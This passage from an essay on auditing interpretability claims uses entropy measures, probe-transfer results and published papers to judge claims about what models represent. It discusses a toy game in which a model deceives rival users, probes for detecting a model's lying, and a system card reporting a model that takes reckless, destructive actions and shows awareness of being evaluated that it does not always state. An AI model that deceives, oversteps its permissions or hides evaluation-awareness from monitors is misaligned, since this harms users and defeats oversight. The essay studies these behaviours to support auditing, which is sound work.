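A reading that predicts 99.5% of answers is useful even though exact supervenience fails. Conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about the answer remains once the auditor knows the base:

H(A | B) = −Σ_b p(b) Σ_a p(a | b) log₂ p(a | b)

Here p(b) is the proportion of occasions with base value b, and p(a | b) is the proportion of those with answer a. For a yes/no answer, the result is 0 bits if the base always fixes the answer and 1 bit if the answer is as uncertain as a coin toss. If the 99.5% reading is equally reliable at every value, the result is about 0.05 bits, and two occasions with the same reading would have different answers about 1% of the time.

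In the ideal version of the audience game, the model tells an ally the secret bit and tells a rival the opposite.

| Occasions | Base | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Allies only | The bit | 0 |
| Rivals only | The bit | 0 |
| Half allies, half rivals | The bit | 1 bit |
| Half allies, half rivals | The bit and the audience | 0 |

When the bit is 1 and the audience is unknown, the answer is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so the bit alone does not help predict the answer in the mixed group.

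An auditor can use H(A | B) to define approximate versions of both relations by choosing a small limit ε. Approximate weak supervenience holds if H(A | B) is at most ε in each setting separately, and approximate strong supervenience holds if it is at most ε when she pools the settings. The more pooling raises the average uncertainty, the more the link between base and answer depends on the setting. In the evenly mixed game the increase is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no answer.

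The pooled figure depends on the mix of settings. If only 1% of users are rivals, the uncertainty given the bit is about 0.08 bits, which might fall within a lenient limit even though the model deceives every rival. An auditor worried about a rare audience should weight each setting equally or report each separately.

A low H(A | B) is uninformative if the answer never varies, because it is then zero for any base. The auditor should therefore compare it with H(A), her uncertainty about the answer before she knows the base, to see whether knowing the base reduces that uncertainty.

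Estimates from small samples are usually too low. Probe readings have many decimal places, so each may occur only once in the data. Every reading then goes with exactly one answer, and the formula gives zero even if the readings are random. To avoid this, the auditor can group readings into a few ranges before looking at the answers, and collect many occasions in each range.

An overall deception rate can hide whether a model is following a rule or answering at random. Suppose a model gives rivals a false answer half of the time. It may be answering at random, which leaves an auditor who knows the true bit and the audience with 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Or it may always answer 1, as one of Jayabahu's Llama models did, which leaves no uncertainty. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting the rate separately for each value of the true bit.

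### Extending a claim to new settings

Statistics from the sampled settings cannot by themselves support a claim that the relation between an internal reading and the model's answer will hold in new settings. An auditor also needs a reason to think that whatever connects the reading to the answer will stay the same. Using the same output step in every setting provides that reason for the last hidden state, but not for a probe reading taken halfway through the network.

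Joshi and colleagues describe the problem as one of identifiability. Evidence identifies a quantity if it rules out every other value the quantity might have. They compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same. Only a test with a magnet can distinguish them. In the audience game, the rival trials serve the same purpose as the magnet. To defend a transfer claim, a researcher should therefore list the explanations that fit the data so far and find settings where their predictions differ.

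Jayabahu's results show how hard it is to predict where a probe will transfer. When Gemma-2-9B had to infer the bit, a probe fitted on two of the four prompt wordings recovered it from the other two with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards. But probes fitted on prompts that stated the bit did badly when the model had to infer it, with an AUROC as low as 0.282. A probe fitted on the inferred bit reached 1.000, so the model's activations did contain the information, but in a form that the earlier probes did not detect.

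*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines in which respects a claim about a mechanism in one model might carry over to others, and which functional properties make a mechanism likely to recur. In its experiments, models trained from different random starting weights developed in very similar ways. The stages of development were also closely correlated across different models, though their timing varied somewhat. This gives some reason to expect similar mechanisms in a new model, but it does not establish that equal probe readings mean the same thing in the original and new models, since the same mechanism could use different directions in each.

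A more practical approach judges a method by its results. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers choose measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues object that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which worked on their original data but failed on a different kind of data.

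Which side is right depends on the claim. A company that wants a monitor for one model in one service needs a prediction claim, and it can measure the monitor's errors directly without knowing what the reading represents. The objection applies if the company wants to keep the monitor after retraining the model or use it for requests unlike those it has tested.

### Is there one correct explanation?

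Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's outputs by its internal mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this is possible because networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions: its explanations must concern the model, describe what is really in it, trace causes through a mechanism, and be open to refutation.

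By this definition, even an accurate probe does not explain a model's answers if it only predicts them, because it does not show what causes them. Explanations of the model also leave out search tools and filters, so a claim about a deployed system would need evidence about those as well.

Williams and colleagues question the common assumption that a network has one true division into parts. A sparse autoencoder may find a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the researcher's choices, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. Many take this to mean they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that a biologist may study organisms, organs, cells or molecules, and nobody asks which is the correct level. They propose judging a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose,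 a position known as explanatory pluralism.

The two views can both be right if a network has several explanations at different levels, but they conflict if it can have only one. Joshi and colleagues take a middle position. They would identify the descriptions that the evidence does not distinguish, and assert only what those descriptions have in common. Suppose one dictionary of features has separate entries for speech and music, while another mixes them in every entry and fits the training objective equally well. The fit then gives no reason to say that the network has a feature for speech. Further evidence, such as data in which speech varies while music stays the same, might provide one.

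Supervenience allows several good descriptions, because a model's answers can supervene on its last hidden state, on one small set of features, and on a different small set as well. Showing that the answers supervene on one of these is therefore no evidence against the others. But if a feature has the same value on two occasions and the answers differ, that feature alone does not determine the answer, whatever the researcher's purpose.

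Williams and colleagues also distinguish two senses of "feature" that affect how to read a presence claim. A *vehicle* is something inside the network, such as a direction in the space of hidden states, and its *content* is what it represents, such as the language of a passage. Experiments that find the same direction in two contexts compare vehicles. The claim that the model represents the same thing in both contexts is about content and needs its own evidence, as Gemma's changing truth readings illustrate.

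### Three published claims

*The Truth Was Never Gone* claims that a linear probe can recover the secret bit, the "truth" of the title, from the model's activations. This is a presence claim, and Jayabahu states explicitly that it is not about belief or use. It is much narrower than the claim the title might suggest, that a deceptive model goes on believing the truth.

The evidence supports this claim for the game itself, but the poor transfer to inferred bits counts against one fixed direction tracking the bit in other tasks. The steering results do not support a control claim about the reward-trained Gemma model.

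The title of Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, makes a belief claim. The claim is demanding because lying requires both a belief and an assertion that conflicts with it. Williams and colleagues note that Azaria and Mitchell described their aim as extracting the model's "internal belief". Their evidence was that a probe could distinguish true statements from false ones. This supports a presence claim for statements like those tested, but Levinstein and Herrmann's results with negated sentences count against extending it further. To support the title's claim, researchers would need to show that the model uses the representation and that it asserts something the representation marks as false. According to Williams and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark later took a step in this direction by using interventions to test whether truth directions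 affect a model's outputs.

The third claim comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It adds that interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. "Indicate" is a cautious verb, but "aware" attributes a state of mind, so this is at least close to a belief claim. The claim has several parts that an auditor could test separately.

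The weakest part of the claim is that a representation of wrongdoing is active during these actions. Such a representation can be active just because wrongdoing is the topic, as a representation of killing is when a model reads "Don't kill humans". The auditor could compare two tasks with nearly the same wording, in which the model deletes the same files but has permission in only one. If the representation is equally active in both, it reflects the topic of deletion and not a judgment that the action is forbidden. If it is more active without permission across many kinds of action, a presence claim about transgression is well supported.

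She could then lower the reading during the action and see whether the model becomes more likely to continue, or describes its action differently afterwards. A clear effect would support a control claim if edits of the same size in other directions had no similar effect. To justify "aware", she would also need to show that the representation guides behaviour in ways that fit its content. For instance, the model might conceal the forbidden deletion but not the permitted one, or seek permission when it can.

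The model's own words would not be enough to check these claims. The same system card reports that Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated is significant and "not always verbalized", so a state may affect its behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier model's card, makes a similar point about monitoring written reasoning. The post also objects that most of the evaluators were models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An auditor testing the awareness claim could avoid that problem by asking people who have not seen the readings to judge which actions were transgressive.
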